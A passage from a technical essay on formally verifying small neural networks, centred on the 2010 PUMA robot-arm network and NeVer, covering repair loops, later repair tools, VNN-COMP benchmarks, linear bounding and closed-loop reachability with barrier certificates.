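NeVer proved ±0.45 m with just two added points, an improvement of 12.5 cm on the original network. The bound is still 10 cm too wide on each side. (In the third row, training and solving account for only 10 of the 25 seconds. A misplaced decimal point in HySAT's time would explain most of the gap.)

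Each row ends with a different network, so the table doesn't describe one network's limits. The "safe" verdict applies to the third network of its run, and the verdict at ±0.425 m applies to the thirteenth network of another run. That network was still unsafe at that bound after twelve points had been added, so adding more points doesn't reliably give a tighter bound.

Self-labelling leaves the repair procedure little alternative to stopping at a real counterexample. The network's output at such an input is out of range, so adding it as a label would train the next network to make the same mistake. As a result, the procedure does not correct the inputs that most need correcting.

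Pulina and Tacchella also tried repair without refinement, holding p at 0.5. NeVer again proved the ±0.45 m bound, but took 36 rounds and 59.12 seconds, about 19 times as long as with refinement. Pulina and Tacchella attribute the extra time mainly to retraining, although 36 training runs at two thirds of a second each would take only about 24 seconds. The 35 added points equal a quarter of the original training set, and they warn of a high risk of overfitting.

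### Why self-labelling should help at all

A label that comes from the network contains no information about the arm. It doesn't even give training a reason to change the weights. Let E(w) be the total squared error on the existing examples with weights w, and let ν_old be the current network. Adding s with its own output as the label changes the error to

E′(w) = E(w) + (ν_w(s) − ν_old(s))²

The extra term is never negative, and it is zero at the old weights. So if the old weights were the best possible before, they still are. A perfect training algorithm could return the same network every time, in which case the bound would never improve.

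Real training is imperfect, and each run can end with different weights. Many settings of the 25 weights and biases fit the examples about equally well but disagree elsewhere. The added point may then help because its label is always within the bound, since otherwise the counterexample would be real. The point penalises settings whose output leaves the range at s, where an earlier network came close to doing so.

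Luck may also account for much of the repair's success. Every round produces a new network, and the loop ends as soon as one passes verification. In the first experiment, ten networks, each trained with one random point added, had bounds ranging from ±0.47 to ±0.6 m, and the best came within 2 cm of the automated result. Pulina and Tacchella do not report retraining on the unchanged data or adding random inputs with self-made labels, either of which would have separated luck from the effect of the chosen points. They say that a precise theoretical explanation of why spurious counterexamples help remains to be found.

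A lucky network is as safe as any other once NeVer has proved its bound. Accuracy is more of a concern. Pulina and Tacchella justify self-labelling by saying the network should approximate the target function accurately, but at s₁ it was wrong by 31 cm, and a self-made label would have added that error to the training data. They don't report the accuracy of any repaired network, so tightening the bound may have made the predictions worse.

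The method also needs training to be quick. In *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, Kuper found it hard to imagine the repair loop being practical for networks that take days or weeks to train. Kuper also wondered how the loop related to adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs chosen to fool it. Guidotti and colleagues kept the mechanism in the tool's successor and describe it as a sort of adversarial training guided by verification.

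### Why every new network needs its own proof

Retraining can change all the weights at once, so the old proof no longer applies. Some controls in the first experiment lost bounds, as Pulina and Tacchella also report. In the first round, the tightest bound for one control was ±0.6 m, worse than the original network's. In the second round, training without the random point had given a bound of ±0.4 m. None of the ten controls improved on that, and the tightest bound for one was ±0.56 m, even though every added label was correct.

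The new network can handle all the old counterexamples and still be unsafe. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, study edits meant to remove a behaviour from a small network, for example by switching off some of its neurons. They prove that no finite series of deterministic tests can certify the removal if the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Their construction uses three ReLU neurons to produce a narrow spike between the tested points and zero everywhere else. In one example with two inputs, the edited network passed tests on a grid of 40,401 points and on 300 random inputs, but an SMT solver still found the behaviour in a band 0.0006 wide.

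Such gaps can also arise by accident. Uddin and colleagues found three gaps among 160 ordinarily trained models with four or five inputs, and each gap covered less than two millionths of the domain. Logistic networks can also have narrow bumps, since two steep neurons with opposite output weights are enough to make one.

Verifying the PUMA network again after a repair takes seconds, so there is little reason to skip it. For larger networks, verifying after every change can take longer than the repair.

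### Repair loops and whether they end

Later work made the loop more systematic. In each round, *SpecRepair* (2021) retrains the network from its existing weights, using the original data and a penalty for each real counterexample. A verifier then checks the result. Such a loop guarantees the property if it ends with a proof, but it may never find one.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, analyse an idealised version of this repair loop. Each round finds the weights that perform best while satisfying the property at every counterexample found so far, then searches for the worst remaining violation. They prove that the loop terminates for linear models and single neurons when the property is linear. It can run forever for neural networks with an unbounded input domain, and they leave open whether it always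 terminates for bounded domains like the PUMA's.

The choice of counterexample can also determine whether repair finishes. Suppose their model θ − x, with x between 0 and 1, must never have a negative output, and each repair picks the smallest θ that works for the counterexamples found so far. If the verifier returns the worst counterexample, x = 1, then θ becomes 1 and the repair is finished. If it returns 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on towards 1/2, θ takes each of these values in turn, never gets past 1/2, and the repair never finishes. HySAT returns any violation it finds, so nothing in NeVer prevents this sort of sequence. The problem seems minor in practice, since Boetius and colleagues found that verifiers that stop at the first counterexample usually gave faster repairs on an image classifier and on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks.

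The same paper gives an exact method for repairing linear regression models with one input, which predict positions in a database index. The worst error of such a model is always at an end of the input interval, so two constraints per property replace infinitely many, and a standard optimiser finds the most accurate model that satisfies them. With the tighter of two error limits, this succeeded for 72% of the models, against 58% for SpecRepair. For the other 28%, no linear model meets the limit. The method doesn't work for the PUMA network, because a network with several logistic neurons may have its worst input anywhere in the box.

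### Editing weights and adding patches

Other methods calculate a change that is certain to work. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) relies on piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU, which divide the input domain into regions where the network is linear. Correcting the output at the corners of those regions is then enough. The logistic function has no such regions, so the method doesn't apply to the PUMA network as it stands.

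*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) presents REASSURE, which adds small patch networks to a ReLU network instead of changing its weights. In *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) train patches to reduce the property violation calculated from a verifier's bounds. A calculated violation of zero proves the property. They compared their tool, PatchPro, with four others on 35 ACAS Xu networks that violated one safety property.

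| Method | Counterexamples fixed, of 500 used for repair | Fixed, of 5,000 others | Advice changed on a separate test set | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 95.8% | 95.5% | 13.4% | 20.0 |
| Provable Repair | 100% | 97.3% | 88.8% | 4.2 |
| REASSURE | 100% | 92.2% | 85.1% | 540.9 |
| ART | 100% | 100% | 5.2% | 16.8 |
| PatchPro | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 21.4 |

All figures are averages. The fastest method also changed the most advice, so success on the counterexamples is very little evidence of how a repair affects the rest of the network. PatchPro does not change advice outside the region under repair, because a switch activates the patch only inside that region. However, the patch is as large as the original network, and the output can jump at the region's edge, which would violate a sensitivity limit.

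For the PUMA network, this advantage would mostly disappear. Its output bound applies to the whole input domain, so a single patch for the property would be active everywhere. To keep the patch local, one would first have to find the parts of the domain where the network violates the bound.

Recent weight-editing methods cover more kinds of property. Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, calculate output bounds as a function of the new weights and use these bounds to choose weights that provably satisfy the property. In one test, they train a network to model a geological process within physical constraints, which is closer to the PUMA task than image recognition is. Tao and Thakur (2025), in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, enforce limits on a network's gradients, which determine how quickly its output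 changes as the input changes. Their experiments include approximating a known function as a stand-in for safety constraints in control.

### Repairing controllers in 2026

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) repair controllers that divide a machine's possible states into cells and assign one action to each cell. Their method, ReachECO, changes the action in selected cells until a verifier can prove that the machine stays safe. They prove that the procedure always ends, though the result may be "unknown".

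On a cruise-control task where ReachECO knew in advance which states make a collision unavoidable, it repaired and verified all five controllers in about 2 seconds each, changing 8% of their behaviour. Fine-tuning the same kind of controller until it passed took 25 seconds and changed 97%. For ReLU controllers, fine-tuning took about half an hour and changed 48%. REASSURE changed only 1.2% of a ReLU controller that was safer to begin with, but it added 2,350 parameters, and the verifier couldn't handle the patched network, so the repair came without a proof of safety. ReachECO's changes didn't reduce accuracy as measured by the task's reward, which rose on average from 2,434 to 3,861.

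Another of their experiments resembles Pulina and Tacchella's use of spurious counterexamples. A controller for a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 test drives, but the verifier could not prove it safe. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the verifier then proved the new controller safe. Kresse and colleagues don't know whether those cells contained rare real failures or whether the verifier's approximation was too coarse.

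### Building the limit into the network

A designer can avoid repair by choosing a network that cannot break the limit. For the PUMA bound, it would be enough to pass the output neuron's sum z through one more S-curve and predict

−0.35 + 0.7σ(z)

which always lies between −0.35 m and 0.35 m. Unlike a clamp fitted afterwards, this curve is part of the network during training, so the weights adapt to it. It still doesn't make the predictions right.

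Limits that depend on the input or link several outputs need more complex layers. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) point out in *HardNet++* that penalising violations during training does not guarantee that a network will obey its limits in use. Their layer corrects the output in repeated small steps and, under certain conditions, satisfies even nonlinear constraints to any chosen tolerance. *CAffNet* (2026) uses a direct formula to enforce linear inequalities that vary with the input, and its networks can still approximate any continuous function.

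*ShardNet* (2026) allows the safe outputs to form several separate regions, such as those for passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. It reached lower losses than traditional repair methods in experiments with small control problems. It is slow because the network has to solve an optimisation problem for each output. If ShardNet takes its constraints from a second, unverified learned network, they may be impossible to satisfy, and the controller may then return no command.

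## The PUMA network as a benchmark: solvers, later methods and other robot arms

Later verification tools and competitions use networks other than the PUMA network. It would be a handy benchmark because it has only 25 weights and biases, and an experimenter can make its output bound as tight as they like. But anyone who wanted to repeat the PUMA checks would have to train a new network first.

### What a benchmark needs

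VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, runs every tool on the same files. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines each problem as a network, a property with a precondition and postcondition, and a time limit. A benchmark therefore has to include the weights, the input domain and the thresholds. It is more useful if some answers are known in advance and the problems range from easy to hard.

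| Requirement | PUMA experiment |
|---|---|
| Published weights | No |
| Published input domain | No, the six joint intervals are missing |
| Exact property | Yes, apart from the domain |
| Known answer | Partly: safe at ±0.575 m and unsafe at ±0.550 m, but a reader can't check either |
| Adjustable difficulty | Yes, by moving the thresholds closer to the largest prediction |

Benchmark problems with known answers are useful because verifiers contain bugs. In most competition problems, nobody knows beforehand whether the property holds. If two tools disagree, the organisers run the reported counterexample through the network and accept it only if it violates the property. A false "safe" verdict can therefore go unnoticed when no other tool finds a counterexample.

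Two of the benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) address this. SAT ReLU turns each of 100 random logic formulas, half of which have a solution, into a network that is unsafe exactly when its formula has a solution. Every SoundnessBench problem contains a counterexample placed where standard searches tend to miss it, so a "safe" verdict probably means that the verifier has a bug.

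One 2025 entrant, SobolBox, shows why such checks are useful. It samples inputs, uses local search to look for the largest and smallest outputs, and reports "safe" if those stay within the limits. This tests the network thoroughly but doesn't prove that it is safe. Under the stricter of two ways of judging counterexamples, SobolBox had 55 main-track results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winning tool had none.

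As for difficulty, König (2025) argues in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* that a benchmark should be about as hard as real problems of its kind and cover a wide range. The 2026 competition included a deliberately basic verifier, SuperSimple, partly to find benchmarks that have become too easy. It searches for a counterexample, tries to prove the property with relatively simple bounds, and stops if neither works. The PUMA checks at ±0.600 m and ±0.650 m, which took NeVer one round each, would probably be easy for it. A threshold a fraction of a millimetre above the network's largest prediction would be a better test.

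### Later use of the case

The Genoa group behind the 2010 paper lists its tools and publications on a website called Neural Verification. The list includes the paper but no PUMA network or training data. In *NeVer2*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2024) tested the group's later tool of that name on aircraft collision avoidance, adaptive cruise control, drone hovering and three other control tasks, but not on the PUMA arm.

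The PUMA network was not among VNN-COMP's 25 benchmarks in 2025 or its 30 in 2026. The closest match in form is TLL Verify Bench. Its networks have a single output, each input ranges from −2 to 2, and the property compares the output with one randomly chosen number. But they have two inputs, use a special ReLU design and have at least 17,000 parameters. Another benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, has six inputs, like the PUMA network, and only 275 parameters, but its property concerns the stability of a simulated quadrotor.

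A public substitute would be easy to make, since the arm's formula is known. One could fix six joint intervals, train logistic networks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 hidden neurons, and publish them with a series of thresholds. The results wouldn't be directly comparable with the 2010 results, because a newly trained network would have a different largest prediction.

### The solver comparisons of 2011 and 2012

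NeVer's most precise check, which used the solver HySAT, took almost 27 hours. Either HySAT was a poor solver for such problems or the problems themselves were hard. One way to find out is to try other solvers, which at the time included CVC3, MathSAT and Yices.

Pulina and Tacchella published a comparison of SMT solvers in 2011 and a more extensive one in 2012. The problems were again Boolean combinations of linear constraints that described an MLP. In 2011 they concluded that these problems were hard for the best SMT solvers available, and that this limited verification in practice. In 2012 they presented MLP verification as an outstanding challenge for solver developers. So HySAT doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

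Later papers often reduce these results to a single number. For example, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018) write in *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* that the approach could handle only small networks, with at most 20 hidden neurons.

A limit of about that size is plausible for this encoding, which gives the solver the whole network as one formula. At NeVer's starting precision, three neurons have 1,000 combinations of steps and tails, and 20 neurons have 10²⁰.

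The figure is a limit only for general-purpose solvers of about 2012 using one kind of encoding. By 2017, specialised methods were verifying properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have 300 hidden neurons each, although some checks took days and others didn't finish.

### Forces and torques in a humanoid arm

The Genoa group's later work also used a second robot-arm task, which came from research on a humanoid robot. The network for this task predicts the internal forces and torques in the arm from the positions and velocities of its joints.

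Such predictions help a robot detect contact. A force sensor inside an arm measures the forces from the weight and motion of the arm's own links together with any push from outside. If the sensor reads 12 newtons and the network predicts that the arm itself produces 9 of them, the remaining 3 must come from something touching it. If the network wrongly predicts 12, the robot won't detect the contact.

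An output bound has a clearer safety meaning here than for the PUMA network. If a proof shows that the predicted force never exceeds 10 newtons, a reading of 15 newtons is always at least 5 above the prediction, and the robot will register a contact however inaccurate the network is. The bound doesn't help with light contacts, which the robot misses whenever the prediction is a few newtons too high.

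The task is also harder to learn. The forces in a moving arm depend on acceleration as well as position and velocity, so a network without acceleration as an input can't match the sensor exactly. A complete prediction has six outputs, three for force and three for torque, and each needs its own bound.

### A two-joint arm with a published domain

The 2017 study by Xiang and colleagues includes a robot-arm example that is close to the PUMA network in size and much better documented. A network with five hidden neurons and 27 weights and biases predicts both hand coordinates of a two-joint arm. Its activation function is tanh, an S-curve that runs from −1 to 1.

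The study divides the range of each joint into zones:

| Zone | Joint angles | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Normal working zone | 75° to 105° | Source of all the training data |
| Buffering zone | 60° to 75° and 105° to 120° | Occasional operation |
| Forbidden zone | All other angles | The arm never operates here |

The property is that whenever both angles lie between 60° and 120°, the predicted position satisfies −14 ≤ x ≤ 3 and 1 ≤ y ≤ 17. The training data cover only a quarter of this domain, because they span 30° of the 60° range for each of the two joints. In the PUMA experiment, readers have to guess how far the domain extends beyond the training examples. Here, part of the domain was deliberately left out of the training data, and the proof is about how the network behaves there.

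Xiang and colleagues divided the domain into equal squares, evaluated the network at the centre of each one, and calculated how far the output could move within the square. With squares that extend 0.05 radians either side of their centres, the resulting bounds crossed the edge of the safe region, so the result was "uncertain". They then ran the network on 5,000 random inputs and found no unsafe output. That test alone gives only 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.06% of inputs are unsafe, so they repeated the calculation with squares that extend 0.02 radians either side of their centres, and this proved the network safe.

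The domain is π/3 ≈ 1.047 radians wide and each square in the finer grid is 0.04 wide, so the grid needs 27 squares per side, or 27² = 729 in total. The coarser grid has 11² = 121 squares.

In the 2018 study, Xiang and colleagues proved the same property for the arm with 15 pieces in 0.27 seconds.

### Why it matters where to split

The newer method uses the guided splitting that NeVer lacks. It starts with the whole domain as one box and keeps halving any box whose output intervals overlap the unsafe region. If a box still overlaps it after becoming narrower than a chosen tolerance, the method reports "uncertain". Boxes therefore stay large except where the output comes close to the unsafe region.

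The comparison with 729 squares is a little unfair to the older method, because the first study reports only two grid sizes for the arm, and a grid of between 121 and 729 squares might have been enough.

A larger test in the 2018 study shows a similar saving. For a random network with five hidden layers of ten neurons each, the uniform grid needed 111,556 pieces and 294 seconds, while the guided method needed 4,095 pieces (3.7%) and 21 seconds (7.3%). The time may have fallen less than the number of pieces because the guided method also evaluates every box that it later cuts. Ending with 4,095 pieces takes 8,189 evaluations, which is 7.3% of 111,556.

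With six joints, a guided method can need far fewer boxes than a uniform grid. Suppose a network's output comes close to its threshold only near one corner of the domain, where the proof needs boxes 1/32 as wide as the domain. A uniform grid that fine has 32⁶ boxes, or about a billion. A guided method could start by halving all six intervals, which gives 64 boxes. If 63 of them pass, only the box at the corner needs further splitting. If the same happens in every round, the method has 5 × 63 + 1 = 316 boxes after five rounds.

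Guided splitting saves fewer boxes on real networks. If the output is close to the threshold along a whole face of the domain, small boxes have to cover that face, which takes 32⁵ of them, or about 34 million. If it is close to the threshold almost everywhere, guided splitting produces nearly the same boxes as the uniform grid.

### Straight lines instead of steps

Current verifiers also compute much tighter bounds for each box because they enclose the logistic curve between two sloping lines, while NeVer encloses each step of the curve between two constants.

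The worked example from the interval proof, ν(x) = σ(2x) − σ(x), shows the difference. Take the half of the domain where x lies between 0 and 1. On this side of zero the logistic curve bends downwards, so any tangent lies above it and a straight line joining two of its points lies below it between them. The tangent to σ at 1 gives

σ(2x) ≤ 0.5344 + 0.3932x

and the line joining the ends of the second curve gives

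σ(x) ≥ 0.5 + 0.2311x

Subtracting the second from the first gives

ν(x) ≤ 0.0344 + 0.1622x

which is at most 0.197, at x = 1. Interval arithmetic gives 0.381 on the same piece. The other half of the domain is a mirror image, so two pieces prove a bound of ±0.197, slightly better than the ±0.202 that interval arithmetic reaches with eight. The improvement comes from keeping x in the formulas. When one line is subtracted from the other, most of the dependence on x cancels, as it does in the real network.

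The choice of tangent also affects how tight the bound is. Any tangent gives a valid upper bound here, but the one at about 1.87 lowers the result from 0.197 to 0.1504, compared with a true maximum of 0.1497.

α,β-CROWN, the most successful of the current tools, works in this way on a much larger scale. For a network with several layers, it works out lines for the neurons in each layer and combines them until it has a linear expression in the inputs that bounds the output. The largest value of a linear expression over a box is always at a corner, and the signs of its coefficients show which one. The α in the name refers to adjusting the lines automatically to tighten the final bound, much as the tangent moved in the example.

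Line segments also improve faster than constant steps as the pieces get narrower. Over a piece of width w, the logistic curve rises by up to w/4 but stays within about 0.012w² of the straight line joining its ends. For w = 0.5, these bounds are 0.125 and about 0.003. Halving w halves the first and quarters the second. NeVer needed so many steps partly because constants fit a sloping curve poorly.

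### Splitting cases, and why smooth curves are harder

If the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately, which is called branch and bound. It can split the input box, as in the two-joint arm study, or the range of a hidden neuron.

Splitting neurons works especially well for ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron bends only where its weighted sum is zero, so it is exactly linear in each case if the verifier considers positive and negative sums separately. With m neurons whose sums could take either sign, there are at most 2ᵐ cases. Once every neuron's sign is known, the network is linear and an ordinary optimiser can find its exact maximum. The method therefore always finishes with the right answer in principle, though 2ᵐ can be far too many cases in practice.

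Halving a neuron's range tightens the lines that bound the logistic function, but the function has no straight pieces, so no finite number of cuts makes the bounds exact. Like NeVer, these tools may therefore never reach an answer when the threshold equals the network's true maximum.

Fewer tools support smooth activations than ReLU. König tested eight verifiers that are complete for at least some networks. All eight support ReLU networks, four support the logistic function and three support tanh. The tests used 79 image classifiers, with 100 images for each, and checked whether a small change to the image could alter the label. This table gives the share of problems that at least one tool solved.

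| Activation | Handwritten digits, CPU tools | Handwritten digits, GPU tools | Colour photographs, CPU tools | Colour photographs, GPU tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 77% | 92% | 39% | 95% |
| Logistic | 97% | 51% | 0% | 91% |
| Tanh | 93% | 53% | 0% | 83% |

The percentages are calculated from König's counts and exclude networks with pooling layers. The tools that run on graphics processors did worse on smooth activations, but the CPU tools solved a larger share of the logistic and tanh problems than of the ReLU problems on handwritten digits. The percentages therefore don't show that smooth activations are always harder in practice. The rows also contain different networks, so some of the differences may not be due to the activation function.

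### Where the tools stand

α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP again in 2026. It had already won four years in a row by 2024, according to Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, so this was its sixth consecutive victory. In the main track of the 2025 competition it scored 1,566.9 points out of a possible 1,600 and solved 2,575 problems. NeuralSAT, which combines the search methods of SMT solvers with bounds designed for neural networks, came second with 1,430.2 points and 2,437 problems. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools seem to be converging on linear bounds with branch and bound, run on graphics processors.

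The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, a new verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It finished ahead of PyRAT, NeuralSAT and NNV, which had been in development for years. If verifiers can be written this quickly, benchmarks with known answers become more important, because fewer people will have read the code that produces a "safe" verdict.

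NeVer2 did not enter the 2026 competition. Demarchi and colleagues compared it with two competition tools in 2024, on 499 problems with a limit of 15 minutes each. NeVer2 represents the possible values in each layer as flat-sided shapes called star sets. In its exact mode, it cuts a shape in two whenever a ReLU neuron could be either positive or negative.

| Task | Hidden neurons per network | Problems | NeVer2, exact mode | NNV | α,β-CROWN |
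|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 172 | 100 | 61 | 170 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 30–90 | 15 | 15 | – | – |
| Cartpole | 128 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lunar Lander | 192 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 |
| Dubins Rejoin | 768 | 96 | 6 | 2 | 96 |
| Drone hovering | 48–448 | 16 | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | | 499 | 332 | 271 | 482 |

NeVer2 performed comparably to α,β-CROWN on some of the smaller networks but solved only 6 of the 96 Dubins Rejoin problems. Demarchi and colleagues attribute this to the number of star sets, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A faster mode that never splits the star sets can prove safety but can't confirm a violation, which limited it to 179 solved problems in total.

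Besides speed, the tools differ in which preconditions they can represent. The other two tools failed in the cruise-control row because they couldn't represent its precondition, which isn't a simple box. A box is often a poor description of a robot arm's permitted poses, so the ability to handle other preconditions could matter there too.

Ladner and colleagues report that VNN-LIB 2.0, the version of the standard file format released in 2026, has a formal grammar and allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one query. These changes remove some limitations that Cordeiro and colleagues had criticised. An engineer could now ask directly whether a repaired PUMA network stays close to the original, without first merging the two.

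### What this implies for a network of PUMA size

The competitions don't include the PUMA network, but results on larger networks suggest that current tools would handle it very easily. In the 2024 comparison, α,β-CROWN solved all but two of the ACAS Xu problems, whose networks have a hundred times as many hidden neurons. It stopped early on those two because of a memory fault. It also supports the logistic function.

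The straight-line bounds support the same conclusion. To prove ±0.575 m, NeVer had to reduce its step width to about 0.193, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.048 in each neuron's output. By the estimate above, a straight line has about the same error over an interval of length 2. Three or four straight pieces per neuron should therefore match the accuracy of about thirty steps.

The total time might not fall much, since α,β-CROWN took 6.0 seconds just to start up in the 2025 competition, and NeVer's whole check at ±0.575 m took 6.16 seconds. But the result would be more precise, because each further check could halve the 2.5 cm gap that contains the network's largest prediction. Eight checks would locate it to within 0.1 mm, provided that none of the thresholds fell too close to the maximum for the tool to reach a result.

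Bounding the network's largest error would be more useful. Pulina and Tacchella bounded the prediction ν(x) but said little about how far it could be from the true position f(x). The formula for the two-joint arm, l₁ cos θ₁ + l₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂), has the form of a small network with two hidden neurons and cosine activations. The PUMA's formula can be written the same way, because a product of sines and cosines equals a sum of cosines of combined angles. Subtracting the output of this network from that of ν gives a combined network that computes ν(x) − f(x), and a bound on its output is a bound on the error.

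α,β-CROWN supports trigonometric functions, and one competition benchmark, on power grids, already builds sines and cosines into its networks to check physical constraints. So a proof that a small network never misplaces the hand by more than, say, 35 cm looks feasible with existing tools. For the 2010 network, the missing weights and joint intervals rule it out.

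## From a safe output to a safe movement

Suppose a network controls one joint of a robot arm by commanding its acceleration, and a proof shows that every command lies between −2 and 2 rad/s². The joint is turning at 1 rad/s towards the end of its permitted range, which is 0.1 rad away, and the network commands the hardest braking it can. A joint that turns at speed v and slows at a constant rate a travels

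v² / 2a

before it stops. Here that is 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25 rad. The joint reaches its limit after about 0.11 seconds, still turning at 0.77 rad/s, and would come to rest 0.15 rad beyond it. Every command was within its bounds.

The network should have started braking at least 0.25 rad before the limit. An output bound can't express this requirement, because it allows the same commands at 0.1 rad from the limit as at 2 rad. A clamp on the command has the same weakness.

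### Safety of the closed loop

A proof about the closed loop requires the network, a model of how the arm responds to commands, a set of starting states, a set of unsafe states and a time span. The closed loop is safe if no movement from any starting state enters an unsafe state during that time, which means that the reachable set of the closed loop over that time does not overlap the unsafe states.

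A joint's state includes its speed as well as its angle, so a six-joint arm has at least twelve state variables. Xiang and Johnson note that the exact reachable set can't be computed for most kinds of system. Verifiers therefore either compute a larger set that contains it or find a boundary that no movement can cross.

### Reachability, one step at a time

The first approach alternates between the network and the arm:

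1. Start with a set that contains every permitted starting state.
2. Bound the network's output over that set, which gives a set containing every possible command.
3. Put both sets through the model of the arm, which gives a set containing every possible next state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from the new set until the time span ends.
5. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, report "safe". Otherwise report "uncertain".

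Suppose the joint is between 0.5 and 0.6 rad from its limit and turning towards it at 0.9 to 1.0 rad/s. For states in this range, the network's commands lie between −1.2 and −1.0 rad/s². After 0.1 seconds the joint is between 0.405 and 0.516 rad from the limit, and its speed is between 0.78 and 0.90 rad/s. Those intervals are the input to the next round.

(The last step of Xiang and Johnson's printed algorithm tests for overlap with the safe states by mistake. Their lemma has the correct test.)

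Real controllers update their commands at fixed intervals, and the arm keeps moving in between. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) therefore computes two sets for each control cycle, one containing the states at the end of the cycle and the other containing all the states during it. Without the second set, a proof could miss a joint that passes its limit and returns before the next update.

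### How the error grows

Each round starts from the previous round's overestimate. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, calls this a fundamental challenge of closed loops, because excess width in the bounds on the network's output compounds over time.

For example, a joint's angle x should be 0, and at each step the network commands a correction of −0.5x. The new angle is x − 0.5x = 0.5x, so the error halves. If x starts between −0.1 and 0.1, the real angle is within ±0.05 after one step. Because of the dependency problem, however, interval arithmetic also combines an angle of 0.1 with a correction of +0.05, although the network would command −0.05 at that angle. The computed interval is therefore ±0.15, which is wider than the starting one.

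A verifier that keeps x in its formulas avoids most of this. If it establishes only that the correction is within 0.01 of −0.5x, the new angle must be within 0.01 of 0.5x.

| Step | True range | Intervals | Formula in x, with an error of 0.01 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.1 | ±0.1 | ±0.1 |
| 1 | ±0.05 | ±0.15 | ±0.06 |
| 2 | ±0.025 | ±0.225 | ±0.04 |
| 5 | ±0.003 | ±0.76 | ±0.0225 |
| 10 | ±0.0001 | ±5.8 | ±0.0201 |

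After ten steps, the interval result is useless even though every calculation in it is correct. The other method still adds a new error at each step, but the controller halves the old errors, so the total error settles near 0.02.

Xiang and Johnson combine every state with every command, as interval arithmetic does here. They tested this on a made-up machine with two state variables and a network with five hidden neurons, and proved that the closed loop avoids a given square for ten steps. The example is easy because the machine settles even without commands from the network, which shrinks old errors. A joint under speed commands stays wherever the last command left it, so old errors do not shrink in the same way.

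### What reachability tools can handle

Kochdumper and colleagues represent the reachable states with curved shapes that preserve the link between each state and its command. This table compares their method's solving times, in seconds, with those of two earlier tools on ReLU controllers.

| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Kochdumper and colleagues | JuliaReach | Sherlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
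| Single pendulum | 2 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 300 | 13 | 2,040 | 30 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 100 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Airplane | 12 | 300 | 7 | 29 | failed |

The times for the other tools come from earlier publications, so they may have been measured on different computers. The new method also failed on one small tanh benchmark that another tool, POLAR, verified in 3 seconds.

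The first row is the closest to robotics, because a pendulum with a motor at its pivot is a one-joint arm. The airplane has as many state variables as a six-joint arm, but a PUMA could still be harder to verify, because each joint's movement pushes on all the others and the equations for an arm are long.

Tools for verifying closed loops have their own annual competition, separate from VNN-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition, which applied four tools to 12 benchmarks. In the cruise-control benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car that is following another when the car in front suddenly slows down. The tools have to prove that the cars stay a safe distance apart for 5 seconds. The network makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, so the proof covers 50 decisions.

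The starting set in this benchmark is narrow. The car controlled by the network starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s, the other car starts at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and the gap between them is 79 to 100 m. A proof covers only the first five seconds of this kind of encounter. Covering all of a car's normal driving this way would take a great many proofs.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate has no time limit. It is a function B of the state, chosen so that the states where B = 0 form a boundary between the starting states and the unsafe ones. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, give three conditions:

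- B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s;
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s;
- wherever B(s) = 0, the movement of the closed loop makes B decrease.

To reach an unsafe state, a movement would have to cross the boundary from negative to positive B, and the third condition makes that impossible. If the model gives the state's rate of change as f(s), the third condition is

∇B(s) · f(s) < 0

where ∇B(s) lists how quickly B changes with each state variable.

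The braking joint shows how this works. Let d be the distance left to the limit and v the speed towards it, with v = 0 if the joint is moving away. Try

B(d, v) = v²/3.6 − d

A joint beyond its limit has a negative d, so B is positive there, as the second condition requires. While the joint approaches the limit, d shrinks at rate v, and v changes at the rate ν(d, v) that the network commands. B therefore changes at the rate

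v · (ν(d, v)/1.8 + 1)

which is negative if the network brakes harder than 1.8 rad/s². So the joint never passes its limit, from any start with d ≥ v²/3.6, if

for all d and all v > 0: if d = v²/3.6, then ν(d, v) < −1.8

A joint at rest exactly at its limit needs a separate check that the network doesn't push it further. B(0.1, 1) is about 0.18, so the joint in the opening example starts on the wrong side of the boundary and gets no guarantee.

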